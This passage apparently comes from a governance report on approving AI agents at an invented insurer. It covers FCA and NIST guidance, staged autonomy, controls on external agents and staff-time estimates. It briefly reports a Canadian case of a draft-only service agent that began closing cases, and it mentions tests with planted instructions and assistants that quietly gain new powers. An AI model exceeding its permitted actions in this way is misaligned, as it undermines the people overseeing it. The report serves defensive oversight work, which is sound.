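The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat customers, also thinks agents can widen access to financial tools and support productivity, competition and growth, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Its main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator also wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for firms and technology providers that want to offer agents in financial services. The insurer's reviewers can compare their plans with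 the good and poor practice in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on the regulator's supervision and its testing programmes.

Bain argues that good controls let companies expand agents' autonomy safely, provided the platform enforces the rules on every action. It notes that a written policy works only when someone remembers to check it. Bain also insists that agents demonstrate their performance before they get more autonomy, and recommends starting with reversible actions that could not cause severe harm. Bain sells advice on AI projects, so it benefits if companies go ahead, but the conditions it sets for starting are close to those of the six agencies.

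Much of the disagreement is about whether a company should judge a task's risk before or after applying controls. If C could book any repair with any garage, its task would be fairly risky. With a fixed list of garages, a price limit and a cancellation period, most of its mistakes would do little harm. Controls do less to make a task non-sensitive, because a company can't take back a medical report the way it can cancel a booking. The insurer should therefore be more willing to let an agent take reversible actions than to give it wide access to health data.

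### Where NIST's overlays stand

NIST's control overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 security catalogue to AI, could eventually give companies a more detailed standard than the table above. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the announcement that accompanied the August 2025 concept paper, NIST promised guidelines focused on implementation and based on existing frameworks.

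On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The change follows the executive order on terminology and does not limit the overlays to extremely capable systems. Documents issued before the change keep their old wording, so a complete search requires both names.

Of the five planned overlays, only the one for predictive AI has a draft, an annotated outline that NIST released for discussion on 8 January 2026, ahead of a first public draft. As of its October update, NIST's project page listed no drafts for generative assistants, single agents, multiple agents or AI developers. The outline could help the insurer with a model that scores claims for fraud, but no draft yet covers A, B or C. The insurer can already use SP 800-53 itself for access, logging and incident response.

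### When the other organisation also uses an agent

The insurer's controls weaken when its agent deals with someone else's. Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, distinguish three tiers of governance in their August 2026 report:

- **Singular:** one organisation governs every agent involved.
- **Federated:** several organisations each govern their own agents under shared rules, such as a marketplace's terms.
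- **Open:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and any common standards are voluntary.

With each tier, more of the necessary controls depend on other people. If C and a garage's agent disagree about a booking, the insurer can read only C's half of the exchange and can't test the other agent without the garage's help. C may commit to a booking in seconds, but people and lawyers will take much longer to settle a dispute over it.

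Even a structured form can leave room for misunderstanding, because two organisations can interpret a field such as "authorised" differently. For C, "authorised" may mean that a handler has approved the repair, while the garage takes it to mean that the insurer will pay any final price.

Agents that run on similar models may also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. C checks a date by asking the garage to confirm it ("Thursday 17 December"), which relies on a person reading the message. If an agent built on a similar model reads it instead, that agent may confirm C's misreading.

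Reid and colleagues warn that companies can wrongly place a system in the first tier because they built it to deal with people. For example, a garage could start using an agent tomorrow without any change in C's reach, connectors or settings, so none of the insurer's own records would trigger a review. How often this happens is uncertain. In mid-2026, they found few companies deliberately linking agents, and several of the failures between organisations that they describe come from simulations.

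The insurer can prepare cheaply for garages adopting agents. Its contracts can define "authorised" and "confirmed", require garages to say when an agent handles bookings, and commit the largest garages to a joint test once a year. An alert can also flag any garage that starts answering within seconds overnight, since it may be using an agent. When a garage adopts an agent, handlers should approve C's bookings with that garage until both sides have tested the connection.

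### Decisions for the insurer

The figures below are rough guesses for the invented insurer, in seven-hour days of staff time.

| | A, writing and meetings | B, claims replies | C, repair bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Vendor assistant | Platform-integrated agent | Externally connected custom agent |
| Decision | Approve | Approve for drafts only, one claim at a time | Suspend unattended bookings, then restart in stages |
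| Time before launch or restart | 3 days | 22 days | 89 days |
| Time each year afterwards | 6 days | 30 days | 140 days |

#### Deployment A

The insurer should approve A with its connections to company data switched off. Three days are enough to read the vendor's terms, choose the settings and write the 20 test cases. Afterwards, the weekly settings check takes about 15 minutes and the quarterly test takes a day.

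The table leaves out training, which would take far longer than everything else. A 15-minute session for 2,000 employees takes 500 staff hours, or about 71 working days. The insurer could start with the staff who handle claims and personnel matters, since pasting the wrong text would have the most serious consequences for them.

#### Deployment B

B should be approved to search the open claim with the handler's own access rights and to write a draft. Its 22 days consist of eight for sampling and correcting permissions, six for tests with ordinary accounts and planted instructions, four for a data protection assessment and four for a pilot. Checking all 50,000 files would add about five months, which is hard to justify if B can search only one claim at a time.

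This decision departs from the six agencies' advice, because B reads medical reports. The insurer should record its reason, which is that B shows a handler only material the handler may already read, and that nothing leaves until the handler sends it. If the platform can't confine B to one claim, that reason is much weaker, and B should not have access to claims that contain medical files.

Before launch, someone should also check what else happens when B saves a draft. The Canadian guide describes a service agent that was supposed only to draft replies but began closing cases during a busy period. In some ticketing systems, a reply automatically marks the case as resolved. The Government of Canada recommends limiting such an agent to a short list of actions, pausing it automatically if it tries to change a case's status, and showing users a plain label such as "draft only". B's screen should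 carry that label, and the insurer should review B again if the platform's workflow rules change.

#### Deployment C

C already books repairs unattended, but it should not do so until it meets the requirements for externally connected agents. Handlers should approve its bookings while two engineers spend about five weeks on the destination limits, the gateway and the other controls. Security testing takes another ten days, and garage contracts and data protection take eight days.

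C can then return in stages, adapted from the sequence Bain recommends:

1. C deals with a test garage, using invented claims.
2. C proposes dates for real claims while handlers make the bookings themselves, and an engineer compares the results.
3. C makes real bookings, but a handler approves each one.
4. C books unattended with garages where it has a clean record. Costly repairs still need approval.

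For the third stage, the insurer has to decide how many bookings without an error are enough. If handlers find no errors in *n* bookings, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. C makes 300 bookings a day, so ten working days without an error would put this upper limit at 0.1%. If handlers catch only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 0.17%.

Those 3,000 bookings would include only about ten with each of the insurer's 300 garages. Ten bookings without an error are weak evidence about a single garage, because its error rate could still be as high as 26%. After 30 without an error, that upper limit falls to about 10%. Reaching 30 with a typical garage takes six weeks. Approving all 9,000 bookings at a minute each takes 150 hours, or about 21 days of staff time. Errors will probably turn up along the way, and after each one the engineers should repair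 the cause and restart the count for the garages it affects.

After the restart, C needs about half an engineer's time (110 days a year). Checking 20 bookings each working day takes another 24 days a year, and quarterly attack tests and rehearsals take six days. In one rehearsal a year, handlers should book a day's repairs by hand, so that somebody still knows how to do it if C fails.

At five minutes per booking, handlers would otherwise spend about 890 working days a year booking repairs, so the 140 days C takes are worth it. If C made only 30 bookings a day, it would save about 89 days, fewer than the half-time engineer works. Many small custom agents will save less time than they take, and the insurer would do better to replace them with a form or a feature that a vendor maintains.

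If someone later proposes that C should also pay the garages, the insurer should assess that as a new deployment, because C would then be one of the agents that most concern the FCA.

### Could low-tier systems gain powers unnoticed?

One objection to this approach is that vendors change the systems with the fewest checks most freely. The insurer could approve A as a writing aid and find a year later that it searches the claims archive. Staff get a new Microsoft connector, for example, after seven days unless an administrator intervenes.

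An event on the list triggers a review only if someone notices it, so the insurer also needs to check settings regularly. If changes arrive at random and the insurer checks once a quarter, an unnoticed change lasts about 45 days on average. With weekly checks, it lasts three or four days. Even the assistant column therefore includes a weekly check, which an administrator can partly automate where a console allows settings to be exported.

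Some changes don't appear in any setting. A vendor may alter how a feature works without adding a switch, or A may gain a power through another system, as with the Canadian agent whose replies closed cases. To catch these changes, the insurer can run a short test every month from an ordinary account. The tester asks A to find a dummy claim, send a message to a test address and open a web page. All three should fail. If any succeeds, A now belongs in another column.

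These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it, since an assistant could still gain a power that nobody thought to test. The insurer can limit the damage by keeping A's account out of the claims system, so a new search feature would find nothing there.

### Would one strict standard be safer?

A single standard would avoid arguments about classification and remove the temptation to describe an agent as an assistant to get quicker approval. The main argument against it is that staff will avoid a process that takes too long.

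The best support for this comes from AWS interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects, so a two-week experiment could wait a month for approval. Markovic reports that some teams then stopped asking, and AWS says such policies push AI use "underground". The chief information officer of Boston University estimated that 40 to 50 percent of people there used AI at least weekly, with some of that use outside the systems the university provides.

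The explanation is plausible, although AWS sells AI services and benefits from quick approvals, and interviews can't measure how much unapproved use slow reviews cause. A strict standard also uses up reviewers' time. Suppose 26 of the insurer's 36 known deployments are vendor assistants. Giving each one B's 22-day review would take 572 days of work, compared with 78 days for three-day reviews. The reviewers would then have less time for the few agents that can send data to strangers.

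Tiers help only if the lowest one is quick. The insurer could promise a decision on a vendor assistant within a week. It could also provide a test environment for experiments with agents on the day someone asks, with invented insurance claims and no connection to live systems. A reviewer should check a tool's settings instead of relying on the application form, to discourage people from understating what the tool can do. Bain recommends placing a risk specialist in each priority team, which would help because the specialist would see the agent while the team was still building it.
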